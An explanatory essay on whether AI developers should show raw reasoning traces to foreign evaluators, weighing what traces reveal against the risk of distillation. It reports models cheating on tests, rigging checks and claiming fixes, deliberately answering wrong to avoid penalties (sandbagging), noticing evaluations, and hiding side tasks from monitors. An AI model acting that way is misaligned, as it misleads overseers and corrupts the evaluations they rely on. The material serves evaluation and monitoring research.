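# Showing AI reasoning traces to foreign evaluators: what it reveals and the distillation risk

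## What are reasoning traces, and why would a foreign evaluator want them?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Those steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a raw trace is complete and unedited. Evaluators, who test what a model can do from outside the company that developed it, want raw traces because a trace can show how the model got to its answer as well as whether the answer was right. Companies building competing models want them because they are good training material. When the evaluator works in another country, especially one with its own AI developers, it is hard to ensure that traces shared for evaluation aren't also used for training.

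### How a reasoning model answers a question

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A model that has to answer straight away has no room to write out intermediate steps. A reasoning model writes out its working first, so its answer depends on that working as well as on the question. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who use its Claude models, says that during this working the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the ones that do not hold up.

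A reasoning trace is often much longer than the answer. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* puts its length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. In the guide's sample usage record, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced, so the visible answer was about a seventh of the output.

Reasoning traces "really are just text", as the software engineer Armin Ronacher puts it. Special markers separate the reasoning from the answer, and the developer's software uses those markers to send the two to different places. Because the traces are plain text, anyone who can read them on a computer can usually also save them.

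Models learn to write out their steps through training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version of the procedure. Researchers at DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, instructed a model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They then gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following the format. They did not constrain the content of the reasoning. In one published excerpt, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over.

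### One problem in three forms

The sample problem in Anthropic's guide is to find the largest whole number that divides both 1071 and 462 (their greatest common divisor). Anthropic does not release raw traces, so the raw trace here is invented, in the style of those that open models produce. The summary paraphrases the one in the guide.

The raw trace might run:

> Greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. I could factor both. 462 is 2 × 231, so 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071 is odd, the digits add up to 9, so 9 goes into it: 1071 / 9 = 119. 119 is prime, so the only shared factor is 3. Wait, no, 119 = 7 × 17. So 1071 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and they share 3 and 7. That makes 21. I nearly missed the 7, so let me do it the other way. 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147. 462 − 3 × 147 = 21. 147 is exactly 7 × 21. So 21 again. Good.

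The reasoning summary, a shorter account that the developer shows in place of the trace:

> Use Euclid's algorithm. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly. The answer is 21.

And the final answer:

> The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21.

Someone who sees only the answer learns that the model got it right. The summary adds a method that works. Only the raw trace shows that the model began with a different method, mistook 119 for a prime number, caught the mistake and then checked the result a second way. An examiner who wanted to know how the model would handle larger numbers would care about that mistake. A different model may also write the summary, as happens at Anthropic.

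Real traces are similar but longer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) includes one from DeepSeek-R1 for a harder problem, finding how many terms remain after expanding (x + y + z)²⁰²⁶ + (x − y − z)²⁰²⁶ and collecting like terms. The answer is 1014², or 1,028,196. Near the end of the trace, the model returns to a tempting but wrong idea, that a term survives only if the powers of y and z are both even. It rules this out by trying the exponent 2, where the term yz survives although both powers are odd. The six-step summary printed beside the trace leaves out this detour.

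A reasoning trace is evidence about the model, much as a student's rough working is evidence about the student. But even a raw trace doesn't record everything that happened inside the model. Traces vary in faithfulness, the degree to which they show what actually led to the answer.

### Distillation, teacher and student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to answer similar questions in a similar way. An ordinary customer account can be enough, because distillation does not require the teacher's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

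Developers routinely distill their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that the leading laboratories use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models for customers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and gave them away. Developers object when the teacher model belongs to someone else who has forbidden the practice. According to Anthropic, a competitor can then acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the incentive is real because the teacher's owner has already paid for the most difficult part of the development.

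When the teacher is a reasoning model that shows its traces, each training example can hold a question, a trace and an answer. Given the question, the student learns to write the trace and then the answer, so it imitates the working as well as the result. The divisor problem above is already in that form, and so is the record of almost any evaluation. An evaluator who runs 300 test questions ten times each and saves the transcripts for study ends up with 3,000 training examples, even if nobody intends to train on them.

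### Who the foreign evaluators are

A foreign evaluator is one that answers to a different country from the developer's, or works under that country's law. The same evaluator can therefore be foreign to one developer and domestic to another. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, is domestic to OpenAI and would be foreign to DeepSeek. A similar non-profit in London or Paris would be foreign to both.

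Allied governments have their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the country's science and technology ministry, tests models before release. It has a professional interest in traces. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute describes a common form of oversight in which one AI system reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them.

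The institute's access to American models depends partly on the US government. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, and that it had dropped the request by October 2026. The institute also tests Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek publishes the weights, so the British testers can run the model themselves and read whatever it writes.

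A regulator can require access that an institute can only request. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the law, when the information already gathered is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can fine a provider that refuses access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access can include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and "all levels of access granted to employees" of the provider. The access rules do not name reasoning traces, but a developer whose staff can read raw traces would find it hard to argue that they fall outside that phrase.

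Two other rules in the regulation affect copying. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security for as long as their appointment lasts. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. This makes sense for the evaluator, since a developer that could watch the test would learn the questions, but it also removes one of the developer's ways of noticing that somebody is saving traces in bulk.

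These powers are new. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requesting information from a company is a milder step than testing its model.

Inspectors from a rival state are, so far, hypothetical. If two states agreed to limit some ability of their AI models, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, or to tell each other when a model reached a certain level, each would want to check the other's declarations. The inspected developer would have a reason to make its model look weaker than it is. This is a form of sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test by a model or by the developer who configured it. Developers in the inspectors' own country would be eager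 to have the traces.

### The dilemma

An evaluator needs to know what a model can do, but a test score alone doesn't show why the model passed or failed. A model may fail to break into a practice network because it lacks the skill, because it misread the instructions, or because it recognised that it was being tested (called evaluation awareness) and held back. It may pass a programming test by writing a good program or by exploiting a bug in the test's own software, which METR classes as cheating. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning trace can often tell which explanation is right.

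A model's weights would be better evidence than its raw reasoning traces. An evaluator that had the weights on its own machines could run the model as often as it liked, retrain it to bring out abilities it doesn't readily show, and study its internal workings. But anyone who has the weights has a working copy of the model, so a developer that fears competition has good reason not to send them abroad. Raw traces are the next best evidence. They carry a similar but smaller risk, because a competitor can use copied traces to help train its own model.

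Giving the evaluator less detail is the natural compromise, but it also removes useful information. The choice of method, the false start and the check make a trace informative to an evaluator, and they are also much of what a student model can learn from it. In the divisor problem, a developer that cuts the trace down to the summary withholds some training material, but also removes the mistake about 119.

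The evaluator and its public gain from a better test, while the developer bears the risk of a leak. The size of that risk depends on who reads the traces. With an allied institute, the developer would mainly worry about a careless employee or theft from the institute's computers, whereas a rival's inspectorate might pass the traces on deliberately.

### Showing, to whom, and for how long

People debating access tend to conflate three separate questions: whether a developer shows its traces at all, who gets to see them, and whether the reader may keep them.

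Developers differ on whether to show reasoning traces. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can read its raw traces, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic offer ordinary customers a summary at most. But OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for an evaluation. AWS, which offers Claude through its cloud service, told customers in its guide *Extended thinking* to contact their account team if they wanted the full thinking output of the Claude 4 models. A developer that hides its traces from customers may therefore still be able to show them to a foreign institute.

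Access terms must also settle whether the evaluator may keep the traces. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that limits what it may do with them, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. But METR still received the traces through an API, the connection by which one program sends requests to another. That arrangement is reasonable between two American organisations that can take each other to court, but it would do little to restrain a rival state's inspectors. Any limit on what those inspectors keep would have to rest on what they are physically able to carry away.

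Being able to read a trace is different from having a copy of it. Anthropic's programming customers receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they cannot read. Their software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the encryption as a protection against distillation. An inspector at a screen in the developer's office, by contrast, could read the trace but not take the file home. The inspector could still remember things and take notes, but these would contain far less than thousands of complete traces.

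## What can an evaluator learn from reasoning traces that final answers do not show?

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how test scores can mislead. They read hundreds of records of AI agents at work (models that use tools and act over many steps) and compared what they saw with the published findings of several evaluators, including METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. Some scores were too high because the agent had cheated, and others were too low because the test had faults.

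Besides the agent's reasoning, these records, or logs, contain the instructions it received, the commands it ran, the results that came back and the grader's verdict. An evaluator who runs the test usually has all of that already, but the developer can withhold the reasoning. The case for sharing raw traces therefore depends on what they add to the rest of the log. They add little on some questions but are almost the only evidence on others.

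### What a score can hide

An agent can inflate its score by cheating. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that had to answer factual questions by searching the web. Some found the test's dataset online, noted in their reasoning that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. Programming agents asked to fix a bug have looked up the solution in a later version of the same code. A grader that checks only the final result counts all of these as passes. An attentive reader could catch the cheating from the commands alone, since the log records which page or file the agent opened.

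The reasoning helps more with judging intent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, includes the trace of a model facing a programming task that it supposedly couldn't complete within the rules. The model considers tampering with the clock that times its program and writes that this "is arguably cheating". In another trace from the same kind of task, the model rigs the tests without commenting on it and tells the user that it has made the fix. A model that knowingly breaks a rule is more worrying than one that doesn't realise it has done so, which may only need clearer instructions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a catalogue of cheating that METR compiled with the help of traces. METR concluded that the models knew users did not want this behaviour and cheated anyway.

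A faulty task usually lowers an agent's score. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test where the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative and must follow a written policy. Half of its 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy. In eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. The researchers scored each agent by the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts. Across 13 models, that share averaged 20.8% on the whole test and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks.

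To find the faults, the researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and especially for ones that the better agents failed more often. Two language models then compared failed runs with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. The manual check mattered because GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, while the researchers settled on 25. Finding the faults this way didn't strictly require the agents' private reasoning. Traces would mainly save time, since an agent that meets contradictory instructions may write about the contradiction, which would help the reader find it.

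Sandbagging is different because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake in the final answer. In a case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". In a similar test, Guan and colleagues told a model that showing advanced knowledge of a dangerous subject would prevent its release, then asked it questions on that subject. One trace contains the line "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

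Traces can also reveal misbehavior that a model considered but did not carry out. In some runs, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly, so its final answer matched that of a model that had never considered it. An evaluator would want to distinguish these two cases when judging how the model might behave with more at stake.

Refusals cause a milder version of the same problem. Researchers at the AI Security Institute found that some models refused to continue with a cybersecurity test and others stopped engaging without explanation. The grader recorded both as failures, which made the models look less able than they were. A plain refusal is easy to spot in the final answer, but when a model stops trying without saying why, the reasoning trace may be the only place the reason appears.

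Evaluation awareness can distort a score without producing a wrong answer, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) shows how traces can help an evaluator build a better test. The institute had written test software that imitated real use more closely, and it asked models to tell its tests from real transcripts. On ordinary tasks, the imitation was nearly as convincing as real use. On tasks that offered an opportunity for sabotage, the models could tell the difference. In their reasoning, they cited more sensitive situations and higher stakes than in normal use, which gives the institute specific features to change.

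But a trace that mentions the test proves only that the model noticed it, not that the model acted on it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5's awareness of being tested correlated with its honesty in the test. A correction in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* withdraws the claim that this correlation is clear evidence that one caused the other.

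A correct answer may also come from memory. Test questions circulate online, so a model may have been trained on one along with its solution. A trace can reveal this if the model names the competition that a problem comes from, or states the answer before doing any working. In a related test, Guan and colleagues collected mathematics and physics problems with answers that are hard to guess, and had experts list the known routes to each solution. For example, the experts listed three ways to find the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. When a model gets the answer right, a reader checks whether its trace follows any of the listed routes. If it follows none, the model may have recalled the answer, guessed it, found a new route or skipped writing down the steps. The reader can't tell which, but the correct answer is then weaker evidence of skill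 in physics.

Failures also differ in quality. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a programming agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project. Some failures have little to do with ability. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% only by installing software packages that the test had left out. Near misses matter when the evaluator is measuring a dangerous skill, because a model that plans an attack correctly but fails for lack of a tool is much closer to succeeding than one that never found a weakness. An evaluator can use the commands to see where the model stopped and the reasoning to see whether it had worked out what to do next.

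### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. An evaluator reads the log and trace of every run and sorts the tasks into five groups.

| What the evaluator finds | Tasks | Original result | Corrected treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solved the task as intended | 50 | Pass | Success |
| The model cheated | 10 | Pass | Failure |
| The task was broken | 8 | Fail | Leave out |
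| The model failed on purpose | 4 | Fail | Failure, but possible concealed ability |
| The model could not do the task | 28 | Fail | Failure |

Nobody could have passed the eight broken tasks, so excluding them leaves 92. The model legitimately solved 50 of those, or 54%. To estimate what the model can do rather than what it did, the evaluator can also count the four deliberate failures as successes, which gives 54 of 92, or 59%. The higher figure assumes that the model would have got those four right, and a trace supports this only if the model worked out the correct answer before giving a wrong one.

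Both results are close to the original 60% only because the cheating raised the score by about as much as the broken tasks and deliberate failures lowered it. Another model that passed the same number of tasks without cheating, and was given the same eight broken ones, would have a legitimate success rate of 60 out of 92, or 65%.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count cheats. The table treats the ten cheats as failures. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, so the evaluator could discard them as uninformative, which gives 50 of 82, or 61%. The evaluator could even count them as successes, because finding a loophole takes skill, which gives 65%. Reading the traces helps identify the cheats but doesn't settle how to count them. The choice moves the result by 11 percentage points here, and it moved the result by a factor of more than 20 in METR's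 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What METR concluded about OpenAI's models

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 was an early case of an outside evaluator drawing formal conclusions from a developer's traces. METR used another AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning, and it credits this review with finding that GPT-5 had cheated in many runs. METR says only that the review "helped determine" that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

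METR estimated GPT-5's ability from its results on the tasks. It expresses such estimates as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The traces helped METR decide whether to believe that number.

METR describes its analysis in more detail in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor tested in November 2025. An automated reviewer based on GPT-5 checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also identified seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this adjustment was biased because it had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs.

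METR checked 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging, some by hand and the rest with an automated reviewer. The reviewer flagged seven, all of which were false alarms. It had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in earlier work, so it could have missed a real case. METR described its evidence on sandbagging as weak.

METR had visible reasoning for only those 81 transcripts, so most of its search for cheating must have relied on the model's actions rather than its reasoning. As in the cases above, cheating tends to leave evidence in the commands or the finished work, while a deliberate failure may be visible only in the reasoning.

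By June 2026, cheating had become the main obstacle to measuring a model. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which put the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Discarding those runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

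Each estimate is also uncertain on its own. The 95% confidence interval around 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of its best rivals.

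METR could read the model's raw reasoning, but it does not say in its post how much of the detection depended on it. The three estimates are therefore good evidence that detecting cheats matters, but they don't measure how much traces help to detect them.

METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It partly credited this openness to OpenAI's practice of not training models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. If a later model showed less misbehavior, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have become better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection.

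### Reviewers with and without the reasoning

In a small experiment published in January 2026, METR tested what reasoning adds by giving a reviewer the same kind of transcript with and without it.

METR gave AI agents a main task and told them to also complete an unrelated side task without alerting a reviewer, as a stand-in for sabotage. It used six main tasks, such as looking up a vote count on Wikipedia, and nine side tasks, most of them short. METR told the reviewer, another AI model, only about the main task. The reviewer read the transcript and estimated the probability that the agent had also been doing something else. METR set each reviewer's alarm threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of the runs without a side task.

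On average, reviewers caught 52% of GPT-5's side tasks when they did not see its reasoning and 80% when they did. These figures cover only runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task.

The summary at the top of METR's post gives a much larger effect, of over 50 percentage points, apparently because METR corrected the body of the post but not the summary. METR first published catch rates of 39% and 92%, changed them to 30% and 88% later in January, and changed them again to 52% and 80% in July 2026. Both earlier pairs give a gain of over 50 points, while the current pair gives a gain of 28.

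The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the catch rate rose from 72% to 78%. This may be because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning. But reviewers already caught Claude most of the time without seeing any reasoning, which left less room for improvement, and the two models' results come from different mixes of runs. Measuring what a summary loses would require giving the same reviewers both the raw traces and the summaries from a single model.

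METR rightly calls the work early-stage. It set each threshold using 120 innocent runs, so the position of the 5% line depended on about six of them. It did not try hard to get the best performance from either the agents or the reviewers, and some traces were too long for the weaker reviewers to take in. The 28-point gain is therefore a rough figure for one model on a few tasks.

The reviewer's ability also mattered. When the reasoning was hidden, an agent was more likely to go unnoticed the further its time horizon exceeded the reviewer's. This is a problem for a foreign evaluator who has to rely on a weaker domestic model to check a stronger foreign one. Guan and colleagues found that access to the reasoning made weak reviewers more accurate and helped them improve faster when they had more computing time for each case.

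The larger of the two studies used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It aimed to measure monitorability, or how well a reviewer can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the reviewer sees. The property might be cheating, or something harmless such as whether the model used a particular hint.

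The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the reviewer flags runs that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it does not flag runs that lack it. A reviewer that flags 80% of the runs with the property and 5% of those without it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging every run scores 1 × 0 = 0.

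Plain accuracy would be misleading here because models misbehave at different rates. If one run in a thousand is bad, a reviewer that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but catches no misbehaviour, and it scores zero on OpenAI's measure. The measure stays the same when misbehaviour becomes rarer, provided the reviewer recognises it equally well, so researchers can use it to compare different models.

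Scoring a reviewer requires knowing the right answer, which is hard to establish when the reviewer is judging what influenced a model. Suppose a model picks option D on a four-option question 25% of the time, but 85% of the time when the question includes a hint that D is correct. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers, but nobody can tell which individual answers it changed. Guan and colleagues therefore give the reviewer a full true positive rate if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of the D answers. They still penalize the reviewer for reporting an influence where there was none.

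Researchers compared reviewers who saw only a model's actions and final answer, reviewers who saw only its reasoning, and reviewers who saw everything. Those who saw only the actions and answer did only moderately well, while those who saw only the reasoning did considerably better. Reviewers who saw everything generally did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, since it was relatively easy to monitor from its actions and the hardest of the tested models to monitor from its reasoning.

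OpenAI's researchers also tried questioning the model after it had answered, for example by asking whether it had done anything "sketchy". Reviewers improved more when they could read the reasoning behind the model's reply than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI concluded that models' replies to users disclose little and that their reasoning reveals more. Interviewing a model therefore can't fully make up for an evaluator's lack of access to its traces.

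The exact scores warrant caution because OpenAI was assessing its own models against competitors', and every reviewer in the study was an OpenAI model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers may read reasoning more easily when its style is familiar. OpenAI adds that the tests have limited realism and that models may recognise them as tests.

The hint tests can use only questions on which the hint reliably changes the answer, and there may be few of these. Outsiders who used the released tests on three of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 also found that an average of only 3% to 5% of 500 mathematics questions qualified. Different questions qualified for different models, which makes the models hard to compare.

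The programming tests have a different weakness. They count any pass on certain tasks as cheating because the tasks are supposed to be impossible, but some are possible. One required a program of at most 96 characters, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid one in 93. In another case the limit was so low that the model treated it as a mistake and raised it, which is not obviously cheating. When the critics counted only clear cases of cheating, the reviewer's scores on the tests with length limits rose by about 17 percentage points. The critics also argue that tests of hints or solution methods are weak evidence of whether a reviewer would catch real misbehaviour. These are serious objections to the scores as absolute measurements, but they probably matter less for comparing reviewers with and without the reasoning, since both face the same mislabelled runs.

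### Missing and unreadable reasoning

In 2025 Anthropic researchers published experiments in which they added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. The models often changed their answer to match the hint without mentioning it in their traces. Someone reading such an unfaithful trace would see a plausible argument for the hinted option but would not learn that the hint had influenced the answer.

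The problem persists in newer Claude models. They still follow hints of this kind, though less often when the hint is wrong, and they are more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one. Measured faithfulness also depends on which model judges the traces. When Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same DeepSeek-R1 traces, Claude 3 Opus found noticeably less faithfulness in them.

METR replied in August 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are not fully faithful. The important factor in its experiments was whether the model needed written reasoning to use the hint. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out. When models could exploit a hint only by working something out, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated reviewer to tell that the model had used it.

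The two findings are compatible. Anthropic's experiments show that a trace can omit a simple influence on the answer, and METR's show that it is hard for a model to do complicated work without leaving evidence of it in the trace. Guan and colleagues saw the same difference. In their tests, reviewers usually caught misbehaviour such as cheating and sabotage, except in a set of tasks that lacked a tool or a vital piece of information. In those tasks the model only had to pretend that it had finished, which requires hardly any thought.

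If a reasoning trace from a multiple-choice test shows no plan to fail, that is weak evidence that the model was trying, because picking a wrong option takes little reasoning. The same absence is stronger evidence on a task that takes hours, where a model would have more to work out in order to fail convincingly.

Some traces are hard to read even when nothing is missing. METR found what it calls non-standard language in the reasoning of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One GPT-5.1-Codex-Max trace, about whether to reuse some existing programs, includes the concern that a few may be invalid because of "code illusions", a phrase with no obvious meaning. Much of the surrounding text is in fragments, though a patient reader can follow the argument.

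Odd language in a trace matters only if it stops the reader from finding what they are looking for, and Guan and colleagues designed their measure to detect when that happens. Their definition also depends on the reader, so a faithful trace in French is no use to a reviewer who doesn't know French. They also showed that training can destroy legibility. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its traces became much shorter, and some consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". Their tests detected the change, but a rival developer could deliberately train a model this way. Ordinary training looked less worrying, since monitorability did not decline materially over the training of o3 or an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although two training runs are a small sample.

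Traces would lose most of their value if models could solve hard problems without writing anything down. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Part of the evidence is that, because of their architecture, none of the companies' most capable models can carry out a long chain of dependent steps without writing them out. METR also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without their reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

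That may change as models grow. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, which, as OpenAI points out, gives it more opportunity to reason without writing the reasoning down. In OpenAI's experiments, a smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. An evaluator can't choose the size of the model under test but can ask to run it at a high reasoning setting, where traces are longer and reviewers generally learn more from them.

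## Why do reasoning traces train a student model better than answers alone?

A student model learns from a teacher's text by predicting it one token at a time. An answer may contain only a few tokens, while a reasoning trace contains thousands, which train the student to work through the problem as well as give the answer. In one controlled comparison, a small student scored 28% on a set of hard science and mathematics problems before training. Its score rose to 44% after training on traces but fell to 22% after training on answers alone.

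### How fine-tuning works

Developers usually distill a model by supervised fine-tuning. They start with a student that can already write fluent text and a set of questions with the teacher's responses. At each point in a response, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token the teacher wrote, so a probability of 0.25 produces a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11. The training software then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's token more likely. It works through the whole dataset this way, often several times. The student always continues from the teacher's text rather than from its own guesses, so an early mistake doesn't affect the text it sees when making later predictions.

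Adding up the losses for all the tokens gives minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole response. With traces in the dataset, the software minimises

average of −log p(trace, answer | question)

and without them it minimises

average of −log p(answer | question)

where p is the probability that the student assigns and the vertical bar means "given". The loss with traces has two parts:

−log p(trace, answer | question) = −log p(trace | question) − log p(answer | question, trace)

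In the earlier divisor problem, with 1071 and 462, a student that trains on the answer alone has to make "21" more likely after a question containing those two numbers. It could do that by memorising the pair, which wouldn't help with any other pair. If the student also trains on the trace, the answer is easy to predict, because the working has just reached "147 is exactly 7 × 21". The hard part is then predicting the trace, but each step, such as subtracting twice 462 from 1071 or going back after mistaking 119 for a prime, is small and useful in other problems.

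The DeepSeek-R1 traces that Zhang and colleagues used average about 6,130 tokens, so 10,000 of them give the student some 61 million tokens to predict. Many of these are very easy to predict, like the second half of a common phrase, so the count overstates how much there is to learn. Long traces also leave the student with proportionally little practice on the answer. If a 6,000-token trace comes before a 400-token answer, the trace makes up 94% of the training text. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) gave trace and answer equal weight regardless of length, because a companion study had found that this produced better students.

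### Answers, summaries and traces compared

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in reconstructing hidden traces, but to judge their reconstructions they had to measure what real traces are worth. They took DeepSeek-R1's responses to about 10,000 questions and trained students on different parts of them: the answers, the answers with summaries of the reasoning, or the answers with the full traces. One student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (7B and 8B are the numbers of weights, in billions.)

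They tested the students on competition mathematics (MATH500), on physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam (JEEBench), and on programming (LiveCodeBench). The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training material | MATH500: Qwen | MATH500: Llama | JEEBench: Qwen | JEEBench: Llama | LiveCodeBench: Qwen | LiveCodeBench: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
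| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

Training on traces beat training on answers in all six columns, but the comparison with the untrained students is more mixed. With traces, Qwen gained 15 points on JEEBench but only one point, or five problems, on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already optimised the model for MATH500. Most of Qwen's 11-point gap between traces and answers on MATH500 arose because training on answers lowered its score. Llama had more room to improve on MATH500 and gained 17.5 points with traces.

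Traces raised Qwen's programming score by about four points and lowered Llama's. Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between mathematical reasoning and what the programming test requires, as well as differences in format. The make-up of their data supports this explanation, since they drew their questions from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection in which 89,000 of the 114,000 questions are mathematical and only 20,000 involve code (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025, *OpenThoughts*).

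R1 usually follows its trace with a tidy explanation, so the students trained on answers in this experiment also saw a correct derivation. Training on those answers still left Qwen worse off on all three tests.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found similar damage in a larger student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training it on conventional worked solutions lowered its MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training it on about 4,600 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, raised the score to 89.2%. On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, its responses averaged 825 tokens before training, 687 after training on the worked solutions and 15,902 after training on the traces. Worked solutions may do harm by training a student to end its reasoning too early.

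The token counts also complicate the comparison, because a student that writes 19 times as much uses far more computing power on each question. Some of the benefit of traces comes from teaching the student to use that extra computing power. Neither study compares students given equal computing power per question, which would probably narrow the gap.

Traces don't beat answers alone on every task. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence, using either answers alone or traces, and each method scored higher on one of two benchmarks. But the student had generated those traces itself, so it couldn't learn a stronger model's methods from them.

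### From 800,000 traces to 1,000

DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of distillation at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 800,000 samples from R1. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32B student 72.6%, the 7B student 55.5% and the 1.5B student 28.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far more capable general model but without R1's style of extended reasoning, scored 9.3%.

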